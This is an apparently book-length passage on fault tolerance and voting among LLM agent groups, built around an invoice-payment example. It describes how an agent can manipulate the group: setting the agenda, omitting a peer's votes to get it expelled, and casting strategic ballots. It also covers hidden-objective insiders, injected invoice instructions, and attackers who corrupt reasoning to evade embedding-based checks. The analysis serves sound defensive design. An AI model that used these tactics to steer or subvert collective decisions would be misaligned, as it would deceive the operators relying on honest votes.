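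Some frameworks for language-model agents give one agent this power. Jo describes two of them. In BlockAgents, a fixed leader makes a proposal that the other evaluators debate and vote on. Trusted MultiLLMN rotates the leader and gives more weight to voters with a better reputation. Rotation stops one agent from setting every agenda, but D can still steer the decision on invoice 88 if it is the leader for that decision.

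In a Byzantine fault model, a manipulative proposer counts as one faulty agent, and the group still reaches a single decision. A higher f would not prevent the manipulation, because D relies on the sincere votes of correct agents. A correct proposer must also choose an order and can affect the result unintentionally. The company could fix the order before anyone knows the agents' preferences, so that a proposer who changed it would break a rule. It could also collect complete rankings and apply one voting rule to all of them, but agents could still submit false rankings.

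### Votes left out of the record

Tendermint stores its decisions in numbered blocks. The proposer of block H + 1 includes a participation record, which lists precommits that made block H final. The listed precommits only have to represent more than two thirds of the voting power. Suppose all four agents precommit a payment in block H, and D proposes the next block. D can list only A, B and itself. The payment remains valid, but the record doesn't show that C voted for it.

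Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi contrast this with leaving out a transaction, such as a request to pay an invoice. The other agents still have a copy of the request, so a later honest proposer can include it. Nobody can restore C's precommit, because each block records only the votes on the block immediately before it. A single proposer can therefore permanently keep a correct agent's vote out of the chain.

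The omission can cost C money if the network pays only the voters on the list. C can also lose its membership. Chains built with the Cosmos SDK, a widely used software kit, temporarily remove validators whose votes appear in too few recent blocks. Suppose the company expels any agent that appears in fewer than 80 per cent of recent records. If the four agents take turns compiling the record, D compiles every fourth one and can hold C's share to 75 per cent by always leaving C out. C is then expelled for inactivity although it voted every time. The three remaining agents include D, and a group of three cannot tolerate any Byzantine agent.

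Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi point out that the omission, even if malicious, does not count as a deviation because no rule forbids it. If a rule did forbid it, D could still claim that C's vote had arrived late. Tendermint waits briefly for late votes (one second by default in recent versions of CometBFT), but this helps only against accidental omissions.

According to an early argument, omitting votes is unprofitable because C can retaliate when its own turn comes. This may deter an agent that wants higher fees, but not one that wants C expelled. Ethereum rewards inclusion directly by paying the proposer for each correct and timely vote in its block. However, *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) describes attacks that exploit the reward system to induce self-interested participants to act in an attacker's favour.

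Signed receipts would provide better evidence. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi describe a proposal in which every validator must acknowledge each vote it receives. If D signs a receipt for C's vote and then omits the vote, the receipt and the next block together prove the omission, provided that the receipt identifies the vote, which the proposal does not specify. D could also refuse to sign a receipt. To catch this, auxiliary validators compare lists of who acknowledged whose votes and look for a sharp division into two camps. The method assumes a known maximum message delay, honest auxiliary validators and a group of colluders large enough to stand out, so D acting alone among four agents would probably escape detection.

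In a Byzantine fault model, D counts as one faulty agent and agreement is safe. However, the model doesn't guarantee a complete record. A list of n − f votes may include f votes from faulty agents, so only n − 2f are guaranteed to come from correct ones. In the payment group, that is two of the three listed votes.

That may not be enough if the group determines a winner from the record. Suppose A and C vote to charge an invoice to budget 2, B and D vote for budget 1, and ties go to the higher-numbered budget. Budget 2 should win. If D leaves out C's vote, budget 1 wins by two votes to one.

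### Insincere votes

Suppose the record is complete and the same tie rule applies. A and B vote for budget 1, and C votes for budget 2. D prefers budget 3, then 2, then 1. If D votes sincerely, for budget 3, budget 1 wins with two votes to one each for budgets 2 and 3. If D votes for budget 2 instead, budgets 1 and 2 tie, and the tie rule selects budget 2, which D prefers to budget 1.

A different voting rule would not remove this kind of opportunity altogether. Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that take a ranking from each voter and always select exactly one winner. If there are at least three options, each option can win under some combination of rankings, and voters may submit any ranking, then the only rules under which nobody can ever gain by submitting a false ranking are dictatorships, in which the same voter's first choice always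 wins (Endriss, 2024, *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*).

The theorem does not apply to rules that use chance, and it does not hold for two options. In a simple vote on whether to pay an invoice, an agent that wants to pay cannot gain by voting against payment. But a sequence of such votes can have three possible outcomes, and an agent can then gain by voting insincerely. In the first agenda for the disputed invoice, B helps half payment beat rejection, but full payment, B's last choice, then wins. If B votes for rejection in the first round instead, the vote ties two to two and D's plan stalls.

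D's vote for budget 2 breaks no protocol rule, because the rules require only one valid ballot per round. The company could add a rule that agents must vote sincerely, but nobody could enforce it by looking at messages, because an agent that really preferred budget 2 would have sent the same vote. In Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's classification, breaking such a rule would be a non-observable fault.

Insincere voting can backfire if several voters with similar preferences try it at once and shift the result too far. But *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2008) shows that, under every non-dictatorial rule that can select any of three or more options, a voter will sometimes have a reason to vote insincerely and know that it will be no worse off for doing so, however those with similar preferences vote.

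*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether language models find such opportunities. A program tries every ballot a model could cast and identifies those that would benefit the model. The test distinguishes a successful manipulation from a failed attempt and from an attempt where no gain was possible. The paper reports baselines for the test but no results from language models.

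*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) offers some evidence from a related task, in which a procedure pairs agents with partners according to their stated preferences. Agents that misreported their preferences got better partners under the Boston mechanism, but misreporting often harmed them under a more complex procedure. The agents had full information about everyone's preferences, which voters usually lack, so the experiment shows that LLM agents can manipulate a procedure under favourable conditions but does not measure how often they would do so in a vote.

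A Byzantine fault model covers insincere votes, because a Byzantine agent may cast any vote. It also covers the more hostile members in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026), which pursue a hidden objective, such as preventing consensus, through ordinary messages and votes. Each such agent adds one to f. But every agent with a preference might vote strategically, and if all four agents count as faulty, no guarantee remains. Agreement doesn't require counting strategic agents as faulty, because a strategic agent that follows the signing rules cannot split the group. The company needs to count them only if it wants the result to reflect sincere preferences.

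### Requiring the correct agents' plurality

A designer can specify which decisions are admissible. *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) defines a validity property as a function that assigns a non-empty set of admissible decisions to each combination of correct agents' inputs. *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines a particularly strict property called voting validity, under which only the option with the most votes among the correct agents is admissible.

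The main example has ten agents, three of them Byzantine. The seven correct agents cast three votes for option 0, two for option 1 and one each for options 2 and 3, so option 0 should win. If the Byzantine agents all vote for option 1, it leads option 0 by five votes to three. The correct agents cannot tell which votes are false, so they cannot recover the right answer.

No protocol can therefore guarantee voting validity for every possible set of votes, even with one faulty agent. A guarantee is possible only if the correct agents' first choice has a large enough lead. Let a be the number of correct agents that vote for the leading option, b the number that vote for the runner-up and c the number that vote for anything else. Faulty agents can add f votes to the runner-up, so the lead must satisfy a − b > f. In the worst case, with exactly f faulty agents, a = n − f − b − c. Substituting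 this gives

n > 2f + 2b + c.

Each correct vote for the runner-up thus counts twice in the bound, and each vote for a less popular option counts once. The results assume a synchronous network.

| Guarantee | Lead required | Group size |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plurality despite crashes | More than f | n > 2f + 2b + c |
| Correct plurality despite Byzantine agents | More than f | n > 2f + 2b + c and n > 3f |
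| Correct plurality or no decision, despite Byzantine agents | More than 2f to ensure a decision | n > 3f + 2b + c |

The required lead is the same for crashes as for Byzantine faults. An agent may crash after sending its vote, and the others then count a faulty agent's vote. If all f crashing agents vote for the runner-up, they distort the count as much as f Byzantine agents would.

In the payment group, with n = 4 and f = 1, the three correct agents need a lead of at least two votes, so they must be unanimous. In the budget vote, A and B vote for budget 1 and C votes for budget 2, so the lead is only one, and D can overturn it whether D is malicious or merely strategic. With five agents and one faulty, the correct agents could split three to one and keep their result.

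The agents cannot check whether the condition holds, because they don't know which votes come from correct agents. Xu and colleagues therefore offer a protocol in which a correct agent proposes an option only if it leads by more than f votes in that agent's own count, and a decision needs f + 1 such proposals. If D backs budget 2, each correct agent sees a two-to-two tie and the group makes no decision. D can block budget 1 but cannot get budget 2 chosen instead. The agents can then vote again and abandon unpopular options to produce a clearer lead.

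Voting validity also takes the list of options as given, which leaves room for agenda control. Suppose three of the four correct agents in a group of five want to pay an invoice in full and one wants to reject it. If the proposer lists payment today and payment on Friday as separate options, the three may split two to one. The lead over rejection then falls from two votes to one, so a single faulty agent can again prevent the group from choosing what most of its correct agents want.

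## Agents that follow the voting rules and approve the wrong action

A group can choose what most of its correct agents vote for and still be wrong. Suppose supplier X sends invoice 88 for goods it never delivered and attaches a convincing forged delivery note. A, B and C each read both documents, decide the payment is in order and sign it once, on time and in the right format. The bank receives a complete certificate and pays. No agent has lied, crashed or contradicted itself, so none of the faults in the earlier sections has occurred.

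He and Yu call such a misjudgment an epistemic fault. Their July 2026 preprint, from a single group, contains definitions and proofs but no experiments. The proofs are short enough to check by hand. It is not yet known how often such faults occur or how large the quantities in the proofs are.

### Epistemic faults and honest quorums

He and Yu divide a group into at most f Byzantine agents and the rest, which they call protocol-compliant. A compliant agent proves its identity, answers when asked and signs at most one judgment per decision, but that judgment may be wrong. The agent commits an epistemic fault if it approves an invalid action, rejects a valid one, abstains when the group needs its vote, or assigns the action to a type of outcome that the evidence doesn't support. An action is invalid if it violates the application's condition, for instance that the company pays only for delivered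 goods. The definition assumes that every action either meets this condition or doesn't, even if nobody in the group can compute which.

Whether an approval is an epistemic fault depends only on the result. If the forged note is perfect, even the most careful auditor would approve the payment, and that approval would still be an epistemic fault. The term therefore does not imply carelessness, and better models would not remove every such fault.

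A voting scheme has the honest quorum problem if q compliant agents can all approve the same invalid action, completing the certificate without any Byzantine signatures. "Honest" here means only that the agents follow the voting rules.

How much harm a wrong judgment does depends on what the other agents do.

| Invoice 88 is | A | B | C | D (Byzantine) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | Approves | Approves | Approves | Silent | The bank pays for nothing |
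| Forged | Approves | Rejects | Rejects | Approves | No payment, as it should be |
| Genuine | Approves | Rejects | Abstains | Silent | A legitimate payment stalls |

In the top row, the errors are coherent because several compliant agents converge on the same wrong result. Coherent errors threaten the correctness of the decision. In the bottom row, the errors are dispersive. B and C fail in different ways and don't vote for a wrong payment, but they also withhold the votes that the right payment needs, so dispersive errors threaten liveness. A makes the same mistake about the forged invoice in both rows, but the company loses money only when B and C make it too.

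### Why agreement does not make a decision correct

The argument that a group can agree and be wrong has four premises.

1. A certificate is complete once q different agents have signed approvals of the same action, in the same round and on the same evidence.
2. A compliant agent can sign such an approval for an invalid action, because the voting rules govern the form and number of its votes and not its judgment.
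3. Nothing in the rules stops q compliant agents from doing this at the same time.
4. A consensus protocol that accepts every complete certificate will then settle on the invalid action, and all correct agents will decide the same.

Agreement and a timely decision therefore do not guarantee a correct decision. The second premise is the most open to dispute. In a conventional replicated service, every member runs the same deterministic program to test whether a request is valid. If the company required only that the account cover the payment, each agent's software could check this, and an agent that approved an overdraft would be violating its specification. But the premise does hold for conditions the agents have to judge, such as "the goods arrived as ordered". The third premise is only about what is possible, so the argument cannot be used to estimate how often groups will go wrong.

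He and Yu prove that no rule for counting votes can guarantee correct decisions if it depends only on who signed and what their visible votes contain, and if nothing limits the agents' errors. Under those conditions, even a stricter rule, such as requiring unanimity or giving more weight to agents with a good record, would not give the company that guarantee.

The proof compares two situations. In one, the goods arrived, the delivery note is genuine, and A, B and C sign. In the other, the goods never arrived, the supplier has forged an identical note, and A, B and C sign again. The record of the vote is the same in both: the same identities, signatures, round and verdicts, and the same digests of the payment and the evidence. A rule that depends only on this record must therefore approve both payments or reject both. A rule that rejects every possible record would never approve a fraudulent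 payment, but the company could then never pay anybody.

This shows the rule can fail. To show that it can fail every time, He and Yu choose a pattern of errors in which A, B and C always approve in the second situation, so the invalid payment passes with probability one. The theorem allows this pattern because it places no restriction on errors.

The result means that a guarantee of correct decisions needs some input besides the votes. A designer has to make at least one of the four assumptions that He and Yu name. Voting protocols are still useful, just as they are useful even though they cannot guarantee agreement without a limit on the number of Byzantine agents.

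| Added assumption | Example from the payment scheme | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A validity oracle, which always computes the right answer | A program checks that nobody has paid the invoice before | Works only for conditions a program can decide |
| A trusted verifier | The warehouse manager confirms every delivery | If the manager errs, the votes offer no protection |
| A bound on false approvals | Tests show that more than e compliant agents rarely approve the same bad invoice | Holds only for invoices like those in the tests |
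| Independent evidence | The carrier supplies a signed receipt that the supplier could not have produced | The carrier may be mistaken or in league with the supplier |

The bound on false approvals limits how likely the group is to approve a false invoice. Unlike the other three, it doesn't show whether a particular invoice is genuine. To measure that likelihood, the company needs test invoices whose correct answers it already knows from a program, a trusted person or independent evidence. With the bound, the company can check a sample of invoices this way in advance instead of checking each new one.

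### How many signatures to require

Let e be the largest number of compliant agents that approve the same invalid action. Let u be the largest number of compliant agents whose votes are unusable when the action is valid, because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or return something that cannot go into the certificate. (The usual hierarchy would count late answers as timing faults, so u does not measure only bad judgment.) The threshold q must meet three conditions.

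An invalid action can collect at most f signatures from Byzantine agents and e from compliant ones. To keep it from being certified, the group needs

q > f + e.

The condition for agreement stays as it was, with neither e nor u in it, because a compliant agent signs only one judgment per decision even when that judgment is wrong:

2q > n + f.

For liveness, the worst case is that all f Byzantine agents stay silent while u of the compliant agents are of no use. The remaining agents must be enough to complete a certificate:

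q ≤ n − f − u.

These match the conditions that He and Yu prove. A whole number q can satisfy all three only if n > 2f + e + u and n > 3f + 2u. If no compliant agent misjudges or drops out, e and u are zero and the two inequalities reduce to the familiar n > 3f.

For ten agents with f = 2 and u = 1, a single additional false approval can decide whether any threshold works.

| False approvals (e) | Correctness needs | Agreement needs | Liveness needs | Votes to require |
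|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | q > 6 | q > 6 | q ≤ 7 | 7 |
| 5 | q > 7 | q > 6 | q ≤ 7 | None works |

With e = 5, a forged invoice could gather seven signatures, two from Byzantine agents and five from compliant agents that were fooled. The company would have to require eight signatures, but it can count on only seven for a genuine invoice. Lowering either e or u would make a workable threshold possible again. For example, if every compliant agent reliably approved genuine invoices, u would be zero and q = 8 would work. If u rose to two, no threshold would work, even if compliant agents never approved a forged invoice.

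For the four payment agents, n = 4, f = 1 and q = 3, so the conditions require e ≤ 1 and u = 0. When D is Byzantine, the scheme tolerates a forged invoice fooling one of the other three agents but not two, and one mistaken rejection is enough to block a genuine payment. To allow for one unusable vote, the company needs six agents and four signatures, and can then tolerate two false approvals.

In practice, the limits e and u hold only with a certain probability. He and Yu choose e so that the probability of more than e false approvals is at most δ, and u so that the probability of more than u unusable votes is at most ε. Both limits then hold with probability at least 1 − δ − ε. Agreement does not depend on these probabilities. If δ is 5 per cent for a typical invalid invoice, up to one such invoice in twenty might still be approved. Showing that δ is small takes a great deal of testing.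 A company that tried 500 invalid invoices and never saw more than e false approvals could conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the probability of exceeding e is below about 0.6 per cent.

Such an estimate also depends on who chooses the invoices. An average over ordinary invoices does not protect against a supplier who knows which models the company uses and looks for the rare invoice that fools them. The limit would then have to hold for every invoice the supplier could submit. The estimate can also become outdated, because a new model version, prompt or search tool can change the agents' errors. He and Yu suggest measuring again after every such change, and typically every 30 days regardless.

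Adding agents also changes e. Suppose a hidden flaw makes every copy of one model approve the same bad invoice, and there are enough copies to supply q signatures. The probability of a wrong payment is then at least the probability that the flaw takes effect, however many more copies the company adds. He and Yu illustrate this with invented figures for groups of seven with f = 1. Seven copies of one model have e = 5 and u = 2, so no threshold works. A mixed group has e = 2 and u = 1, so it can use q = 5. Measurements are needed to show whether real mixed groups do this much better.

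### Are these Byzantine faults under another name?

A Byzantine agent may do anything, and that includes approving a bad invoice in good faith. On this view, the company needs no new class of fault, only a larger f. The objection is formally correct. He and Yu themselves prove that a designer can count the e agents as Byzantine and apply the usual rule to f + e faulty agents. This requires

n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1.

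The price is a larger group. The next table compares the smallest groups that work for f = 2 and e = 4.

| How the designer counts misjudging agents | Smallest group | Votes to require |
|---|---|---|
| As Byzantine, six in all | 19 | 13 |
| Separately, with up to four unusable votes | 15 | 9 |
| Separately, with up to one unusable vote | 10 | 7 |

The middle row is the fairer comparison, because a group that tolerates six Byzantine agents also makes progress when all six are silent. In that row, separate counting saves four agents. The saving grows to nine only if the company has evidence that its agents seldom reject or miss genuine invoices. Either saving matters when every vote requires a call to a language model, but both depend on measurements that He and Yu have not made. A designer who counts misjudging agents as Byzantine still needs such measurements, because setting the larger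 f requires knowing e.

A stronger reason for the separate class is that it preserves agreement when the estimate is wrong. Suppose a forged invoice fools all eight compliant agents in a group of ten. If the company counted them as Byzantine, the number of faults would exceed the assumed maximum, and every guarantee would lapse, including agreement. If the company counts them separately, the group still approves the fraudulent payment, but it cannot certify two conflicting payments, because none of the eight signs both.

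It also suits agents that are all fallible. Any language model will eventually misjudge some invoice, so if the set of Byzantine agents has to stay fixed for the life of the group, it might have to include every agent. The limit e applies to each invoice separately, so it can stay at one even if A is wrong about invoice 88 and B is wrong about invoice 89.

Operators can respond to a double vote by showing the two conflicting signatures and revoking the key. An epistemic fault leaves no violation of the voting rules in the record, and expelling the signers would remove agents that followed the protocol. The hybrid model of Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli does not cover epistemic faults, because its deceitful agents contradict themselves and its benign agents do not get wrong decisions approved. He and Yu describe deceitful agents as unable to equivocate, the opposite of the original definition,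 so their comparison with the hybrid model is unreliable on this point.

The boundary between the two classes is less clear when an attacker is involved. An instruction hidden in an invoice might make C approve the invoice, which is a misjudgement within the voting rules, or sign two payments, which makes C Byzantine. He and Yu let a designer count agents under such influence either in e, with a limit that holds against every attack, or in f. The company may choose either, but it has to count every agent that an attacker can steer.

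### When two written votes mean the same thing

The conditions so far assume that all agents vote on one fixed text. Agents often write their own proposals, and the group then has to decide which votes support the same action. If A writes "pay X 500 euros" and B writes "transfer EUR 500.00 to supplier X", the two texts have different digests, so the votes count separately.

He and Yu assume a fixed procedure that converts equivalent actions to one standard form. Their example is two access policies for a cloud storage folder that grant the same permission but list their fields in a different order. Sorting the fields before computing the digest gives both policies the same digest. The opposite case, where agents approve identical text but different permissions, is harder. For example, a wildcard in a policy may cover subfolders in one agent's software but not in another's.

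Treating equivalent votes as different adds to u and may stall a valid action, while treating different votes as equivalent can complete a certificate for an action that fewer than q agents support.

One way to avoid both errors is to restrict what agents vote on. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) limits voting to multiple-choice and mathematical questions, whose answers an algorithm can compare. For free text, *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) treats two answers as equivalent if a language model trained to recognise logical consequence gives a probability above some threshold that each follows from the other. With such a threshold, agent A's answer may match B's, and B's may match C's, while A's and C's fall just short of matching, which leaves it unclear whether the three form a quorum. In *Reaching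 Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, users can require that a minimum number of answers in a round be equivalent. The system tests equivalence by exact match or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

A language model can also sort the votes into groups, but it may sort them differently each time. In *AgentGrad* (2026), a model grouped the same texts five times. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance, agreement between the runs was 0.515 for one set of texts and 0.412 for another. The texts were suggestions for improving prompts, and votes may be easier to sort. But some of the variation is inherent in the task, because several groupings can be valid at different levels of abstraction (*Calibrated?*, 2026). For example, "pay in two instalments" and "pay half now and half in June" could count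 as the same vote or as different votes, depending on the level. If the bank and the agents use different levels, they will disagree about whether a certificate exists.

#### A protocol that certifies meaning

Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) built a four-step protocol that certifies the agents' reasoning along with their verdict. Their paper, *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, is a preprint, and in the revised version of June 2026 they withdrew several claims from the first.

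1. Every agent submits a verdict, a rationale and a list of the evidence it relies on. A broadcast procedure ensures that all honest agents receive the same submissions.
2. Software groups the submissions by verdict and selects the largest group, which must have at least 2f + 1 members.
3. An encoder, a model that computes embeddings, turns each submission into a direction in space, so that texts with similar meanings should point in similar directions. The software looks for at least 2f + 1 submissions in the group that all lie within 0.65 radians, or about 37 degrees, of one of them.
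4. If it finds them, the agents sign a digest of the verdict and of a rounded average of the directions. If not, they sign the verdict alone, provided that it leads by at least one vote. Otherwise the round ends without a decision.

The tests used ten agents with f = 2, so a certificate needed five signatures, fewer than the seven that the overlap argument requires. The protocol instead achieves agreement because every honest agent computes the same digest from the same submissions and signs only that one. The encoder must therefore produce identical results on every machine. When Xu, Ounis and colleagues encoded their texts a second time, the numbers differed by up to 0.00000036. Rounding hides most differences of this size, but a value close to a rounding boundary can round differently and change the digest.

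#### Attacks on the reasoning

The agents judged whether evidence supported, refuted or was insufficient to decide each of 50 claims about the climate. In the first version of the study, the two attackers mostly voted for a different verdict from the honest agents. This put them in a different group, so the comparison of meanings in step 3 was never tested against them. The revised version adds attackers that give the honest agents' verdict, cite real evidence and corrupt only the reasoning. Some alter the scope of the reasoning, for example by changing "some regions" to "all regions". Others replace it with an argument the evidence does not support. In half of the 200 attacks, the attacker also imitates the honest agents' style.

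Xu, Ounis and colleagues compared several methods of distinguishing these attacks from 400 honest submissions. The table gives the percentage of attacks each method catches when it wrongly flags at most 5 per cent of the honest submissions.

| Method | Altered scope, plain / disguised | Replaced reasoning, plain / disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between embeddings | 0 / 2 | 6 / 8 |
| Words shared with most other submissions | 38 / 40 | 80 / 68 |
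| Evidence cited by most other submissions | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o as a judge (ten claims only) | 30 / 10 | 40 / 50 |

Counting shared words worked far better than the trained encoder. Xu, Ounis and colleagues explain that sentence encoders learn to ignore wording and respond to topic and stance, which these attacks leave unchanged. Honest agents also differ from one another more than a typical attack differs from them. Keeping 90 per cent of the honest submissions would require a radius of at least 0.94 radians, which would also let in most of the attacks. The paper concludes at one point that no filter can work on free-text reasoning. Its results for shared words contradict that claim, though they support the narrower one about embeddings.

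Word counting gives exactly the same result on every machine, which removes the problem with the digest. But it is easy to fool in principle, because "pay X, not Y" and "pay Y, not X" contain the same words. Xu, Ounis and colleagues did not test an attacker that copies the honest vocabulary and reverses the meaning. The honest agents and the attackers all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so stronger attackers might do better against word counting. The method also does not detect coherent epistemic faults. If all ten agents rely on the same forged delivery note and describe it in the same terms, their word counts match.

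#### What a check on meaning adds

Xu, Ounis and colleagues prove that comparing meanings cannot make the certified verdict more reliable without reducing the number of decisions. To be sure that the verdict has the most support among honest agents, a group needs a lead of more than f votes. Their protocol can ensure this by requiring more than (n + f)/2 submissions with similar meanings. For ten agents with f = 2, that is at least seven. At most three agents can then support anything else, so the verdict leads by at least four votes and a plain count would also approve it. In the tests, the two methods approved the same claims. Each approved 72 per cent of claims when the attackers wrote without seeing the honest submissions, and 64 per cent when the attackers had read them first.

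With its original settings, the protocol did worse than a plain count on one claim. Five honest agents found the evidence insufficient and three thought it supported the claim. Both attackers voted "supported", which tied the vote, and the protocol's fixed tie-breaking order put that verdict first. The five "supported" submissions were similar enough to pass step 3, so the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict and included both attackers in the certified group. The software had checked the leading verdict's margin only when the comparison of meanings failed. Requiring a one-vote lead in every case prevents this, but lowers the share of claims decided from 90 to 88 per cent when the attackers cannot see the honest submissions.

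A signed summary of the reasoning may still help an auditor who no longer has the original texts. Xu, Ounis and colleagues gave a simulated auditor only the signed average of the embeddings and asked it to tell faithful accounts of the group's reasoning from corrupted ones. It caught 21 per cent of the corrupted accounts and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the faithful ones. Given an ordinary digest of the texts instead, it caught none, because even a faithful paraphrase has a different digest. An auditor who has the signed texts can recompute the average, so the signed copy adds nothing.

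The format of the votes mattered more than the method of comparison. In a small experiment with eight claims, Xu, Ounis and colleagues had agents write either free text or answers of at most six words. With short answers, the typical distance between an honest submission and the centre of the honest group fell from 0.430 to 0.020 radians, while the typical attack stayed at about 0.7. The short honest answers were nearly identical strings, so a program could have compared them without an encoder. The payment agents could likewise fill in a form with fields for the supplier, invoice number, amount, currency and date, which the bank could compare directly. The form does not cover the agents' reasons, so three agents that approve a payment on incompatible grounds would still produce a valid certificate.

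## Errors with a common cause and agents that act together

The proofs of agreement hold for any f faulty agents, whatever made them fail, so they don't require failures to be independent. The difficulty is justifying the choice of f. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of capturing each of the four payment agents. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of capturing two or more is about 0.06 per cent, and f = 1 looks safe. Now suppose all four agents run on one server, which the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of capturing. Each agent is as likely to be captured as before, but one break-in captures all four, so the chance of exceeding f is about 17 times as high.

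The limit e on false approvals has the same weakness, since a cause that misleads one agent may mislead the others too.

### Five voters, each wrong one time in five

Suppose five agents decide by majority whether invoices are genuine, and each agent is wrong about 20 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, the probability of a wrong majority is the sum of the probabilities of exactly three, four and five wrong votes:

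10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.058.

The group is therefore wrong about 6 per cent of the time. Five copies that always err together are wrong 20 per cent of the time, so the company pays for five model calls but is no more accurate than it would be with one.

Real groups probably fall in between. In the middle row of the next table, a shared cause misleads all five agents on 10 per cent of invoices. On the rest, each agent errs independently, often enough to bring its overall error rate to 20 per cent.

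| Errors | Average number of wrong votes | Three or more wrong | Four or more wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| Half from a shared cause | 1 | 11.0% | 10.1% |
| Always together | 1 | 20% | 20% |

Testing each agent separately would give the same result for all three groups, so to estimate e, the company has to count how many agents err on the same invoice. A stricter threshold can't replace this count, because requiring four votes instead of three removes hardly any of the risk when half the errors have a shared cause, though it removes most of it when errors are independent.

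### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. The method is as reliable as promised only if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

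Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

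Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from both universities failed together. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Alternatively, testing may remove individual slips and leave shared misconceptions behind.

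No test case in the experiment made more than eight programs fail, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time, although few projects could afford that many versions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that voting is useless. Knight and Leveson conclude only that N-version programs may be less reliable than they would be if the versions failed independently, and they limit this result to the application they tested. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

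Joint failures are much harder to measure when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates, and that the arguments for assuming it without experiments are too weak. A company can count the errors its agents share if each agent gets about one invoice in five wrong, but not if each must get only about one in a billion wrong.

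Language models have made it easy to produce additional versions of a program, and Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again. The old problem of shared errors remains. According to He and Yu, a 2025 study, *Coding Triangle*, found that errors in code written by language models cluster, although mixing models made the results more robust.

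### How often language models share errors

The evidence on voting among language models is mixed, and the type of question seems to matter. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied questions whose answers can't be conveniently checked. Across five benchmarks and models, polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer, even with 25 times the computation. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which appears to report the same research, adds that the models often agreed but in many cases made the same mistakes.

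Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, measured how strongly errors go together. They turned 4,183 medical exam questions into 8,366 statements, half of them true and half false, and asked 12 models to judge each one. In their statistical model, each language model has a hidden score on each question and answers wrongly if the score falls below a threshold. The score of model j is

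Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j,

where U and ξ_j are independent random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. U is common to all the models, and a low value represents a question that all of them find hard. Each ξ_j belongs to one model. The correlation ρ is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if equally accurate models always err together.

On the medical questions, ρ was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families. On a general-knowledge test, it was about 0.8 among OpenAI's models and 0.6 to 0.7 across families. These figures describe the hidden scores, not the percentage of errors that two models share. Turkmen and colleagues fitted the statistical model only to individual models and pairs, but it also closely reproduced how often various numbers of models were wrong at once.

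They used it to prove that adding models cannot eliminate error. For a given U, the models err independently, so in a very large group the share of wrong votes settles at a value that depends only on U. If U is low enough, that share exceeds one half and the majority is wrong, however many models vote. For equally accurate models with the same correlation between every pair, the error rate of an ever larger group approaches

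Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where α is the accuracy of each model and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. The next table applies the formula to models that are wrong 20 per cent of the time.

| Correlation ρ | Corresponds to | Error rate of an unlimited group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 0% |
| 0.45 | Different families, medical questions | 10.5% |
| 0.75 | Same family, medical questions | 16.6% |
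| 1 | Identical errors | 20% |

Five independent voters would together have an error rate of 5.8 per cent, which is lower than that of any number of equally accurate models from different families.

The actual votes gave little benefit. A majority vote among the five most accurate models was wrong on 17.0 per cent of the medical statements, while the best single model, GPT-5-chat, was wrong on 16.9 per cent in one of the runs. Turkmen and colleagues reached an error rate of 16.3 per cent by choosing five models for the information each added to the others and learning from past answers how to interpret each pattern of votes. Another method, which penalised overlap between models' answers, selected several weak models, and a majority vote among its five choices was wrong on 22.0 per cent. A company that replaces good payment agents with worse ones just because they are different may therefore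 lose accuracy.

The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025 and told them to answer in one word, without reasoning. Current models that reason before answering may have different error patterns, so these correlations should not be used directly to estimate e for payment agents.

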